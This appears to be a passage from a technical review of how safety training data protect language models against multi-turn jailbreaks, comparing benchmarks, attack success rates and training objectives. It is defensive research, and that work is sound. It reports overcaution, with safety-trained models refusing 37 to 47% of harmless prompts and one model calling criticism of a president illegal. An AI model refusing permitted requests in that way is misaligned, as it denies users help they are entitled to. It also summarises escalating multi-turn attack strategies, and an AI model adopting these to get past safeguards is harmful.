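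Consistency should also make a model that starts by declining keep declining. *Same Request, Different Boundary* supports this, but the user there didn't push back. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) covers conversations in which the user did push back but wasn't an attacker. Models answered medical questions, either with all the possible answers shown at once or with the user suggesting them one after another. In the second setup, accuracy fell by 16.4 points on average, but the abstention rate fell by 32.4 points. Abstaining from a medical question differs from refusing a harmful request, but both require the model to keep saying no while the user keeps asking.

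If the model's earlier replies are the main problem, adding more attacks with harmless openings won't be enough. The training data also needs examples where the model stops partway through a harmful task, like the half-drafted scam email described earlier, and others where it keeps refusing when the user presses. It should also include conversations where the model justifiably refuses an early request but helps with a reasonable one later, so that it doesn't learn to turn down reasonable requests just because it refused earlier.

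### Long contexts

Conversations are usually longer than single prompts, and a model trained for safety mostly on short examples may be less reliable in long contexts. *LongSafety* (2025), a long-context safety benchmark, shows that the effect of length varies by model. Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the researchers added more text to the same instructions. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed.

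Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly with a training set also called *LongSafety*. They fine-tuned two chat models on safety examples that averaged 40,900 tokens. They also made a short version with the same questions and answers but without the long contexts. They mixed each version in equal parts with general long-context data, then measured how often the models chose a safe response on a multiple-choice test with long contexts.

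| Safety data in the mix | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| Anthropic's public preference data | 44.7% | 52.3% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% |
| Short version of the new data | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Long version of the new data | 54.5% | 63.7% |

The two older safety sets, which have short examples, helped little. Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data plus general long-context data can't replace long safety data, but the short version of their own data produced more than 60% of the total gain on both models. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the right kinds of question, and the long contexts added another four or five points.

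Length probably explains little of the gap in ordinary conversations. A five-turn exchange may contain only a few thousand tokens, far fewer than the examples Huang and colleagues used, which were mostly long documents. In *SafeMT*, attack success rates for ten models rose markedly between a single prompt and a two-turn dialogue, which is too short for length to matter much. Extra turns also don't necessarily make a model less safe. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) reports that safety scores stayed stable over several turns as users clarified that they meant no harm, while the answers became more useful.

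*SafeMT* also reports that reminding models of their safety policies during a dialogue made them follow those policies better. The models evidently still had the relevant training but had stopped applying it reliably. If a conversation's length or the distance from the original instructions causes this, developers could put some of their existing safety prompts at the end of long, ordinary conversations and might not need new kinds of attack.

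### More tries

The most sceptical explanation is that a conversation mainly gives the attacker more chances. If each try has a probability p of success and the tries are independent, then over n tries

```
chance of at least one success = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

An attack that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A study that compares one single-turn attempt with a ten-turn conversation could therefore find a large gap even if conversation did not make the model any easier to attack. If extra attempts explain the gap, an attacker who sends enough varied single messages should do almost as well as one who holds a conversation.

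In a Scale AI study, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) report that experienced red-teamers succeeded more than 70% of the time in conversation against defences with single-digit success rates under automated single-turn attacks (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). The study can't show how much of this difference comes from the number of turns, because the attackers also differed. Up to three people worked on each request, for up to 30 minutes each, and they could change their approach whenever something failed.

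The red-teamers used more than one turn in 91.6% of their successful attacks, but they had no reason to limit themselves to one. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing human and automated attacks, and they suggest restricting people to a single turn in future work. They gave the automated side some variety by combining six attacks and counting a success if any one worked. The human success rate was still between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher on the three defences where they could make this comparison. The six automated attacks therefore can't replace a skilled person, but a skilled person limited to single messages might still do well.

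Conversation may help an attacker discover what works, even if the resulting attack no longer needs a conversation. *M2S* provides some evidence for this. It condensed the successful conversations from the Scale AI study into single messages, which succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and in some cases more often than the original conversations. The Scale AI collection contains only attacks that had already worked, so these rates would be lower for a representative sample of conversations.

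Recent work confirms that the number of tries matters. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under equal budgets and found that some lost much of their advantage, so a reported ASR partly measures how much searching the attacker could do. It did not compare them with single-turn attacks. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared the two types, allowing one attempt each for the same harmful aims, and reports that conversations still did better. Its single-turn prompts all came from one automated generator, so a more varied set might have narrowed the gap.

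If each reply in a conversation were an independent try, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would grow with every turn, but the share of safe replies at any given turn would stay the same. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), that share kept falling as simulated users persisted for up to 101 turns, even with models that had refused at first, so more tries alone can't explain the result. The researchers suggest that earlier concessions and unsafe replies stay in the history and make further ones more likely. Better-aimed messages later in the conversation could have the same effect.

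How much conversation helps an attacker may also depend on the type of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) describes attempts to make AI agents carry out unauthorised payments. At three of the test's difficulty levels, 10 of about 38,200 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of about 36,400 multi-turn attempts, a roughly fourteenfold increase in the success rate. But 112 of the 130 successes belonged to one category of attack, and the other categories gained little or nothing from extra turns. The researchers warn against generalising from this one domain. Still, an average over many attacks can suggest that conversation weakens a model against all of them when most of the effect comes from one technique.

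If conversations draw out more unsafe answers mostly because they give attackers more tries, developers can protect them by making each try less likely to succeed, and varied single-turn examples may be enough to do that. Cutting the chance per try from 10% to 1% would reduce the chance of at least one success in ten tries from 65% to about 10%. This assumes that a try in the middle of a conversation is no more likely to succeed than one at the start. If earlier messages make later tries more likely to succeed, single-turn training could lower the success rate for opening messages but leave it almost unchanged for later ones.

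## Can training on single prompts protect a model in conversation?

Some researchers argue that safety learned from single prompts mostly doesn't carry over to conversations, so developers need conversations in the training data. Others argue that single prompts can be enough if the training objective, the formula that training tries to minimise, makes better use of them. It would be convenient if the second group were right, because a set of attack conversations covers only the strategies in it, while very different conversations can end in much the same harmful answer.

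Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a circuit-breaker defence that used only single-turn examples, and it did much worse in conversation. This is evidence that training on single prompts is not enough to protect a model in conversation.

### A steep drop on models that accept images

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, report a similar gap across several training sets. They compared versions of two Qwen2.5-VL models, which accept images as well as text. Some versions were trained on single exchanges and others on conversations. TIS, SPA-VL and SaFeR-VLM are earlier methods that use single exchanges. The table shows the percentage of safety tests passed.

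| Training | 3B, single prompts | 3B, conversations | 7B, single prompts | 7B, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.30 | 12.55 | 56.21 | 24.66 |
| TIS | 73.20 | 26.94 | 82.51 | 36.68 |
| SPA-VL | 73.53 | 23.81 | 77.14 | 37.28 |
| SaFeR-VLM | 72.02 | 32.38 | 74.48 | 55.19 |
| Conversations, SFT only | 79.85 | 41.61 | 83.64 | 50.31 |
| Conversations, full SaFeR-Steer | 81.84 | 55.58 | 87.89 | 64.89 |

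The 3B model trained with TIS fell from 73.20 to 26.94, and the one trained with SPA-VL fell from 73.53 to 23.81. The conversation test has 3,227 dialogues, which average about six turns. A language model produced most of them by expanding prompts from existing single-turn benchmarks into dialogues that start harmlessly and become risky later.

The scoring rule makes these drops hard to interpret. GPT-5 nano rates the safety of each answer from -3 to 3. Only a firm, neutral and concise answer gets a 3. A correct refusal that lectures the user gets a 2, and a bare refusal gets a 0. A single prompt passes only if the answer gets a 3, while a conversation needs an average of at least 2.8.

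Suppose a model has a 73.2% chance of scoring 3 on each turn of a six-turn conversation, and the turns are independent. If all its other answers score 2, a conversation can include one of them and still pass, so the model passes about 49% of the time. If all its other answers score 1 or less, a single one fails the conversation, so the model passes about 15% of the time. The reported 26.94% lies between these figures, so the scoring rule could produce a fall of this size even if the model behaved no worse in conversation. The model probably did behave somewhat worse, since the harmless opening turns should have been easy for it.

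The starting model's score also fell, from 48.30 to 12.55. TIS more than doubled that model's conversation score, so some of the effect of its training carried over. On the 7B model, SaFeR-VLM even scored higher in conversation than SFT on conversations, 55.19 to 50.31. These results are consistent with protection carrying over in part, to a degree that depends on the training method.

These results carry over to text models only in part. In both settings a user can spread a harmful purpose over several messages, but a model that accepts images may also fail because it does not connect a late message to a picture from several turns earlier. The size of the fall therefore does not reliably predict what would happen with text alone. The models are also fairly old and small. On the newer Qwen3-VL 8B, the full method raised the conversation score by 14 points, compared with 40 to 43 on the two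 older models.

### Training on conversations instead

SaFeR-Steer begins with SFT on 12,934 conversations. One model plays the user and adapts a prepared script to the replies, while another writes safe answers. Hu and colleagues keep only conversations that score well for both safety and helpfulness. Reinforcement learning on 2,000 more conversations follows, in which a "tutor" model scores each reply and then writes the next user message in response to it. The reward for a whole conversation is

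```
λ × (lowest turn score)  +  (1 - λ) × (average turn score)
```

If four replies score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.7. With λ at 0.5, the reward is 0.4, so the one bad reply lowers the reward more than it would if the scores were simply averaged.

To test the effect of the number of turns, Hu and colleagues trained the 3B model on either single prompts or conversations, using SFT alone and SFT with reinforcement learning. SFT on single prompts raised the conversation score from 12.55 to 21.77, but adding reinforcement learning on single prompts lowered it to 17.14. SFT on conversations raised the score to 41.61, and adding reinforcement learning raised it further to about 55.5. Hu and colleagues conclude that multi-turn supervision is "necessary" for safety in conversation.

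The difference is large, but the number of turns may not explain all of it. A six-turn conversation gives the model six answers to learn from, while a single prompt gives it one. The test conversations also came from the same kind of process as the training conversations. On an outside benchmark, *SafeMT*, the full method lowered the ASR from 25.6% to 6.2% on two-turn dialogues and from 33.5% to 20.8% on eight-turn ones. Hu and colleagues didn't report *SafeMT* results for the models trained on single prompts, so these results support their method but don't show that it needs training conversations.

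Training on conversations also improved safety on single prompts. The full method scored 81.84 on the 3B model and 87.89 on the 7B model, compared with 73.53 and 82.51 for the best single-exchange method. A developer who switches to conversations therefore needn't expect to lose single-turn safety. But the training conversations ranged from one turn to ten, so they included some single prompts. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the safe answers, and better answers may account for much of the gain.

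### DOOR: a new objective with little transfer

The case for the second position begins with a weakness of DPO. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, point out that DPO stops pushing the model towards the safe answer once that answer has gained enough on the harmful one. The strength of the push is proportional to

```
σ( -β × [ change in log π(y_safe)  -  change in log π(y_harmful) ] )
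```

where each change is measured from the start of training. In the earlier scam email example, the push starts at 0.5. Once the refusal's log-probability has risen by 5 and the email's has fallen by 8, it is σ(-1.3), or about 0.21. Learning can therefore slow down while the refusal is still unlikely.

Their method, DOOR, replaces the comparison with two separate goals:

```
loss = -log π( y_safe | x, first k tokens of y_harmful )
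       - (2/β) log σ( -β log[ π(y_harmful|x) / π_ref(y_harmful|x) ] )
```

The first term is SFT on the safe answer, and its training signal doesn't weaken as the gap grows. The refusal in this training text comes after the opening of a harmful answer, so the model learns to stop after it has begun to comply. The half-drafted scam conversation described earlier would teach something similar, but there the harmful text is in a previous reply. The second term makes the harmful answer less likely. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot".

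Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on 400 harmful requests and 400 general examples, none of them conversations. When a test forced Llama's answer to begin harmfully, the original model went on to give a harmful answer 54.7% of the time. Training with DOOR cut this to 5.5%, and training with W-DOOR cut it to 3.4%. In conversations, the attack success rate for Llama fell only from 52.1% to 48.9% with DOOR and 44.7% with W-DOOR. Out of 94 test conversations, attacks succeeded in three fewer with DOOR and seven fewer with W-DOOR.

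Gemma's results were more mixed. W-DOOR lowered the ASR in conversations from 55.4% to 34.7% and ordinary DPO lowered it to 44.6%, but DOOR lowered it only to 52.5%. Zhao and colleagues call the multi-turn gains marginal overall and suggest that this may be because the training data lacked multi-turn or long examples.

The test replayed conversations recorded with the original model, including that model's replies. A trained model that would have refused at the second turn couldn't do so, because the recording already contained a cooperative answer there. On the other hand, the user couldn't adapt to the trained model's replies.

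The second limitation may matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B on the recorded conversations and found an ASR of 21.3%, compared with 52.1% for the original model. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a live attacker of the same type, and its success rate was only ten percentage points lower against the circuit-breaker version than against the original. Although the two teams used different requests and judges, a defence that looks strong against recorded conversations may give much less protection against a user who can react.

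### Contrastive erasure: three changes to the objective

*Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure*, a paper from October 2026, builds on DOOR and reports much larger gains from similar data. Its method, "contrastive erasure" for short, trains on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer, without any conversations or general examples.

The researchers first prove that a low loss on single prompts guarantees nothing about conversations by itself. Two models can have the same loss even if one is safe at every turn of a conversation and the other at none. They then derive conditions under which protection does carry over:

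```
risk in conversation  ≤  [ 1 - ρ × (1 - e^(2ε - Δ)) ] × B  +  L
```

B is the sum of the probabilities that the original model would give to unsafe words at the points a conversation reaches. ρ is the share of B at points that have a matching training example, meaning one with the same harmful purpose. Δ is how far training suppressed unsafe words in those examples, ε is how much can change between an example and the conversation it matches, and L is any new risk elsewhere.

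Suppose ρ is 0.8, Δ is 2 and L is zero. If ε is 0.5, the bracket is about 0.49, so the limit on risk is roughly half of B. If ε is 1, the bracket is 1 and the training guarantees no reduction. Single-turn training therefore has to suppress harmful answers strongly enough to outweigh the difference between a prompt and a conversation. The researchers didn't measure these quantities for their models, so the formula explains how protection could carry over but doesn't show that it did.

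The first change to the objective concerns the safe answer. For each token, the method compares the original model with a copy from which someone has removed the internal direction associated with refusing. It then adds a discounted share of the scores of later tokens:

```
r_j = log π_ref(y_j) - log π_no-refusal(y_j)
G_j = r_j + λ × G_(j+1)
loss on the safe answer = - sum of w_j × log π(y_j)
```

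The weight w_j depends mainly on G_j. In "I cannot help", suppose r is 0.6 for "I", 1.0 for "cannot" and 0 for "help". W-DOOR's type of weighting would favour "cannot", which has the highest r. With λ at 0.5, G is 1.1 for "I" and 1.0 for "cannot", so "I" gets more weight because it leads into the refusal.

For the harmful answer, the method concentrates on up to ten positions where the model being trained favours the harmful token most, relative to the original model. It also tries to make likely substitutes less probable, since a model that can't use one harmful word may simply choose another. At each position it builds a target from the harmful token and the ten tokens the model currently rates most likely, and uses the loss

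```
loss on the harmful answer = -log σ( 0.5 × H - 1 )
```

H is roughly the average of -log π over the target tokens, so the loss falls as those tokens become less likely. The ten likely tokens can include safe ones, and the formula doesn't guarantee that every harmful token becomes less likely.

The last change replaces general data with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which is the direction and strength of the change that training would make to the model's parameters:

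```
total loss = A + λ_ret × ‖gradient of A‖
```

Here A is the sum of the losses on the safe and harmful answers. The penalty favours solutions where each further step changes the model only a little, which should help preserve its other abilities.

### How much carried over

The researchers tested the method with seven multi-turn attacks, two that replay fixed user messages and five that adapt to the model's replies. An attack succeeds if any reply in the conversation is harmful. They also tried seven other training methods, including DPO, DOOR and W-DOOR, on the same 400 pairs. The table gives the average ASR over the seven attacks for the three smaller models.

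| Model | Before training | DPO | DOOR | W-DOOR | Contrastive erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.3% | 59.0% | 59.7% | 53.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 58.9% | 61.3% | 59.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 56.4% | 55.0% | 54.1% | 49.9% | 27.3% |

Contrastive erasure roughly halved the attack success rate (ASR) on all three models, while DPO on the same pairs barely changed it. On Qwen 3.6 27B, contrastive erasure lowered the average ASR from 47.1% to 34.4%, and every other method raised it. But X-Teaming, an automated attacker that used about 70 turns per request, still succeeded against Qwen 3.5 9B 76.7% of the time.

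The results for Qwen 3.5 27B are harder to use because its seven published scores before training are identical to those of Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost certainly an error. Some scores for the other training methods also repeat across models.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, most of the benefit seems to come from how the model learns to refuse. Removing the new weighting of the safe answer raised the average ASR from 27.1% to 50.4%, while removing the loss on the harmful answer raised it only to 34.9%. Adding the weighting to ordinary DPO lowered DPO's average from 58.9% to 41.3%.

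The method is also sensitive to its settings. The ASR was 27.1% at the chosen λ of 0.5, but 43.6% when λ was 0 and 40.3% when it was 0.9. Doubling the limit of ten positions and ten substitutes raised the ASR to 46.6%. The researchers explored these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the final results, so the Llama figure is probably optimistic. They used similar settings for the other models, so those results are better evidence that the method works beyond the model they tuned it on.

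Some of the gain comes from extra caution. Llama's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. With a weaker gradient penalty, they fell to 12.2%, close to W-DOOR's 11.8%, and the ASR was 31.3%, compared with 59.3% for W-DOOR. Indiscriminate refusal therefore can't explain most of the advantage on this model, at least as measured by single prompts, but conversations may be different. In one published example, a user asked which criticisms people most often make of the current president. The model refused, describing criticism of political leaders as illegal or harmful, and the judge counted this as a successful defence.

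### Do the two sets of results conflict?

The findings agree on standard training methods. DPO and SFT on single prompts did little to protect text models in conversation, as Hu and colleagues would predict. The findings conflict over Hu and colleagues' stronger claim that training on conversations is necessary. They tested that claim with their own SFT and reinforcement learning but didn't try contrastive erasure. If the results for contrastive erasure hold up, a model can improve substantially without training on conversations.

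Training on conversations may still protect a model better. The contrastive erasure study included no comparison with models trained on conversations. A different 2026 method, also called *TRACE*, used conversations to train Llama 3.1 8B to assess the user's intent before each answer. The trained model's average ASR over seven multi-turn attacks was 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the original model. The two studies used different attacks, harmful requests and judges, so the 14.5% can't be compared directly with the 27.1% for contrastive erasure.

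The two scoring systems also reward different behaviour. In the contrastive erasure tests, any refusal counts as a success for the defence. The method's safe training answers have a median length of 14 words and include only 222 distinct refusals for 400 requests, so they probably teach the model to refuse briefly. Hu and colleagues score a bare refusal 0 out of 3 for safety. A model that behaves the same way in both sets of tests could therefore have a low ASR in the first and fail most conversations in the second.

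A direct test would be to train two text models with contrastive erasure, one on single prompts and the other on conversations that contain the same requests and the same number of answers. Both models would then face attackers who adapt, as well as harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. The harmless conversations are essential because a model could become safer in conversation just by refusing to continue whenever a subject sounds risky, and XSTest, which contains only single prompts, can't detect this.

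## What changes when multi-turn attacks are added to the mix?

Developers can train on two public sets of multi-turn attacks with safe replies, SafeMTData and XGuard-Train. Researchers have mostly added them to general data, without a matching set of single-turn attacks. Their results therefore show what multi-turn attacks add to ordinary helpfulness training, but provide less evidence about how to combine them with single-turn attacks.

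### SafeMTData and its cost

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced SafeMTData in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*. They took 600 harmful instructions from the training data for circuit breakers, the single-turn defence described earlier, after filtering out overlap with their test set, HarmBench. An automated attacker tried to get a DeepSeek chat model to comply with each instruction over the course of a conversation. A judge model then found the first harmful reply in each conversation, and Ren and colleagues replaced it with a refusal. The set has 1,680 conversations, nearly three per instruction, although they mention only 1,000 successful ones in an appendix.

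They mixed each safety conversation with two ordinary ones from UltraChat, a public set of general dialogues. Safety data therefore made up a third of the mix, close to the 40% in *WildTeaming at Scale*. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3 8B on this mix, once with 500 safety conversations and once with all 1,680.

| Safety conversations | ASR | Maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Chat (MT-Bench) |
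|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78% | 77.9 | 58.5 | 66.5 | 6.6 |
| 500 | 34% | 75.5 | 55.5 | 66.8 | 6.1 |
| 1,680 | 32% | 73.3 | 52.4 | 66.9 | 6.0 |

The first 500 conversations lowered the ASR by 44 points. Adding the other 1,180 lowered it by only two more, but the maths and coding scores fell about as much as they had with the first 500. Each drop on HumanEval is only five problems out of 164, which could be chance. The total drop on GSM8K is about 61 problems out of 1,319, which is harder to dismiss as chance.

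Ren and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. But they didn't train a model on UltraChat alone, so the refusals may not be the cause. A finished chat model can lose some ability when it is trained to imitate another model's answers, even if none of those answers is a refusal.

They also trained circuit breakers on each kind of data. The ASR was 28.0% with single-turn data and 16.5% with the conversations in SafeMTData. Even with single-turn data, circuit breakers did slightly better than ordinary SFT on conversations, which left the ASR at 32.0%. As with contrastive erasure, the training objective mattered as well as the number of turns.

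All these rates were measured with the attack now usually called ActorAttack, which also generated SafeMTData. The harmful requests in the test were new, but the style of conversation was familiar to any model trained on SafeMTData. *WildTeaming at Scale* had the same problem with its own disguised test prompts.

### XGuard-Train and a second attacker

In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a much larger set, XGuard-Train, and tested both sets against two attackers. They started with 10,000 direct harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, spread over 13 risk categories. Their attacker, also called X-Teaming, used these prompts as goals in conversations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, adapting to the models' replies. Where an attack succeeded, the researchers replaced the harmful reply with a refusal that explains the problem and fits the conversation so far.

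The full set has 30,695 conversations with an average of 5.1 turns, almost the same length as SafeMTData's. Its conversations are probably more varied than SafeMTData's, since X-Teaming's messages scored 0.47 on a measure of variety based on text similarity, compared with 0.29 for ActorAttack's.

For the training comparison, Rahman and colleagues used 14,000 of the conversations. They trained three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The first used only Tulu-Mix, a general instruction set, and the other two each added a different safety set. In the table, the single prompts come from WildGuard's test set, and the GSM8K score is the share of maths problems solved.

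| Model and training data | ASR, X-Teaming | ASR, ActorAttack | ASR, disguised single prompts | ASR, direct single prompts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general data alone | 80.5% | 44.0% | 25.8% | 6.7% | 0.59 |
| Llama, with SafeMTData | 93.7%* | 8.9% | 27.3% | 7.3% | 0.57 |
| Llama, with XGuard-Train | 52.2%* | 18.9% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 0.59 |
| Qwen, general data alone | 79.2% | 21.4% | 27.3% | 10.0% | 0.70 |
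| Qwen, with SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 26.1% | 11.2% | 0.33 |
| Qwen, with XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 28.8% | 13.1% | 0.63 |

The two starred figures come from a stronger version of X-Teaming, with 50 attack plans per request instead of 10 and up to 10 turns per conversation instead of 7. The Llama baseline of 80.5% comes from the weaker version, so the rise to 93.7% is not evidence that SafeMTData made Llama less safe. The fall to 52.2% probably understates the benefit of XGuard-Train.

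The paper's text also gives different numbers from its table. In the text, X-Teaming's ASR is 49.1% against Llama trained with SafeMTData and 22.6% against Llama trained with XGuard-Train. The 28.3% improvement claimed in the introduction matches these numbers. Averaging each with the ActorAttack result gives 29.0% and 20.8%, a relative reduction of 28.3%. The text's numbers are lower than the table's and may come from the weaker attack. If so, they are the right ones to compare with 80.5%, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

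The Qwen figures are a better guide because they have no stars. XGuard-Train cut X-Teaming's attack success rate from 79.2% to 40.9%, while SafeMTData hardly changed it.

### Protection against an unfamiliar attack

Rahman and colleagues suggest that SafeMTData fits ActorAttack too closely. But each training set did best against the attack that had generated it, which was ActorAttack for SafeMTData and X-Teaming for XGuard-Train. XGuard-Train has the better average over the two attacks because its gain against X-Teaming was larger than SafeMTData's gain against ActorAttack.

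Each set's results on the other attack are more informative. XGuard-Train lowered the ASR against ActorAttack from 44.0% to 18.9% on Llama, but only from 21.4% to 18.2% on Qwen. SafeMTData lowered Qwen's ASR against X-Teaming by less than two points. Protection carried over substantially in only one of these three cases.

Other tests of SafeMTData are more favourable. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to train three chat models by SFT, then tested them on ActorAttack and two attacks that were not used to make the data. The ASR fell for every model on all three attacks. On one of the unfamiliar attacks, Qwen's ASR fell from 62% to 18%. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) also trained the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B on SafeMTData and UltraChat. Its ASR fell from 51.6% to 9.4% on one unfamiliar attack and from 87.8% to 28.3% on another.

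The number of tries may explain much of the disagreement. He and colleagues allowed one conversation of up to five turns per request. X-Teaming's standard version can try ten plans of up to seven turns each, and only one plan needs to work. If a single conversation succeeds 28.3% of the time, the earlier formula for repeated tries gives about a 96% chance of at least one success in ten. That figure is too high because the formula assumes independent tries, and a request that a model refuses once is more likely to fail again. Still, the same trained model could look well protected in one test and almost defenceless in the other.

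X-Teaming may also have been an unusually hard test for SafeMTData. Rahman and colleagues chose the attack's settings by trying them on a Llama 3 8B chat model that they had trained on SafeMTData. X-Teaming then succeeded against that model 91.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the original model. The training might have made the model more vulnerable, or the attack might have succeeded more often because its settings were tuned to that model.

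The comparison also can't show why XGuard-Train did better against X-Teaming. XGuard-Train supplied more than eight times as many conversations as SafeMTData, with a different attacker and different refusals. The small gain between 500 and 1,680 SafeMTData conversations suggests that more of the same would add little against a familiar attack. More might still help against an unfamiliar one, since extra examples in *WildTeaming at Scale* helped most with unfamiliar disguises. A fairer test of variety would use 1,680 conversations from each set.

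### Effects on single prompts

In the experiment with Llama and Qwen, adding conversations to the training data did little to protect the models against single-turn attacks. The attack success rate on disguised prompts rose or fell by about two points or less. On direct prompts it rose in all four cases, by between 0.6 and 3.1 points. The changes were larger on Jailbreak Trigger, another set of disguised prompts, and also differed in direction. Adding XGuard-Train raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 10.0% to 18.0% but lowered Qwen's from 8.75% to 5.5%.

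He and colleagues found a clearer side effect. Training on SafeMTData sharply lowered the chat model's multi-turn ASR but raised its ASR on WildGuard's single prompts, from 36.4% to 41.8% on disguised ones and from 3.9% to 9.0% on direct ones. The training didn't weaken the model against every kind of single prompt, since ASR fell from 32.3% to 12.7% on DAN, the collection of human-written attacks used in earlier comparisons.

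One possible explanation is the structure of the data. In SafeMTData, the refusal replaces the first harmful reply, which often comes after several cooperative ones, and UltraChat consists of ordinary helpful dialogues. If training covers every reply, the model gets a lot of practice answering a user's first message and very little refusing one, and a single-turn attack is always a first message. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the improvement on DAN.

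This side effect doesn't always occur. *MUSE* (2025) reports that multi-turn preference data lowered the ASR on single-turn attacks, and Hu and colleagues' conversation training also improved safety on single prompts. But a developer who replaces single-turn attacks with conversations can't assume the old protection will remain, and including both kinds would be an easy precaution.

### More refusals and lower maths scores

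SafeMTData contains no harmless conversations that resemble its attacks. UltraChat supplies ordinary conversations, but general data often fails to prevent over-refusal. Lu and colleagues measured refusals of harmless prompts after training on SafeMTData with SFT, and with DPO using added harmful answers as the rejected responses. The table gives the average ASR over their three multi-turn attacks and the average refusal rate over four sets of harmless single-turn prompts.

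| Model | ASR before | ASR, SFT | ASR, DPO | Refusals before | Refusals, SFT | Refusals, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 9.4% | 37.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.2% | 15.0% | 24.7% | 8.2% | 46.7% | 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 25.8% | 30.5% | 12.1% | 45.9% | 30.5% |

After SFT, the models refused between 37% and 47% of the harmless prompts, roughly four to six times as many as before. Such models refuse harmless questions like how methamphetamine harms the body. DPO caused fewer needless refusals but gave less protection. Lu and colleagues warn that the attack success rate is unreliable when over-refusal is this high.

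These over-refusal tests contain only single prompts. The models might over-refuse more in harmless multi-turn conversations, since almost every training conversation about a sensitive subject ended in a refusal. They might also over-refuse less if the training taught them to help until the user's purpose became clear.

Harmless look-alikes seem to help here as well. *X-Boundary* introduces a training method of the same name that adds harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The method trains the model to keep its internal representations of those questions and their helpful answers separate from its representations of refusals. On Llama, the average ASR was 9.2%, about the same as with SFT, but the model refused only 14.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 37.2% with SFT. The training objective changed along with the data, so the look-alikes may explain only part of the improvement.

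The most alarming decline in the comparison by Rahman and colleagues is in mathematics. With SafeMTData, Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 0.70 to 0.33, while with XGuard-Train it fell only to 0.63. But the SafeMTData model improved from 0.15 to 0.19 on MATH, which is harder. A model that had lost half its ability in arithmetic would be unlikely to get better at harder mathematics, so something else, such as a change in how it laid out its answers, may have lowered its GSM8K score.

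Other experiments found much smaller losses. He and colleagues report that training the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B on SafeMTData lowered its GSM8K score from 86.5% to 81.0%, and Lu and colleagues report a drop from 80.7% to 76.4%. Across their SFT experiments and the original one by Ren and colleagues, the loss was between about three and six points. That is a more realistic estimate than 37 points, though it is still a noticeable loss from adding fewer than 2,000 conversations.

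The amount of general data might explain why the SafeMTData result is so much worse. Rahman and colleagues combined Tulu-Mix with each safety set "in a 1:2 ratio". If they kept that ratio for both, the XGuard-Train mix had more than eight times as many general examples as the SafeMTData mix, which could help preserve or improve the model's mathematics. Their wording doesn't make clear which side of the ratio is general data, so the safety share could be one third, as in the original SafeMTData experiment, or two thirds.

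### Conversations in a reward model's data

A reward model can also learn from a mix of single prompts and conversations. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, give a full breakdown of one such mix. Their system, HARM, uses a safety reward model trained on 113,593 preference pairs:

| Source | Pairs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference set | 51,166 | Single-turn |
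| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 42,393 | Multi-turn |
| Answers from open models, rated by GPT-3.5 | 20,034 | Single-turn |

Conversations make up 37% of the pairs by this count. The true share may be lower, because Anthropic's data may include some comparisons made after the first message.

From PKU-SafeRLHF, Zhang and colleagues kept only the single-turn pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, because pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers made the reward model less accurate on the team's own test. Meta, by contrast, kept many pairs of the latter two kinds for Llama 2.

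On Anthropic's multi-turn test set, the HARM reward model agreed with human preferences 72.5% of the time, compared with 74.7% for Meta's safety reward model and 71.0% for its helpfulness reward model. The result is respectable for such a small training set, but part of that set came from the same source as the test. Zhang and colleagues tried several mixes but didn't publish a comparison, so their results don't show how much the 42,393 multi-turn pairs contributed.

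They used the reward model to score replies during attacks, then retrained their automated red-teamer on the messages that had drawn the least safe replies. The retrained version was better at moving a conversation from safe replies to unsafe ones on all three chat models they tried, and it improved most against the models that had resisted best. The mix was therefore useful for finding failures in conversation, though they didn't use the reward model to train a chat model directly.

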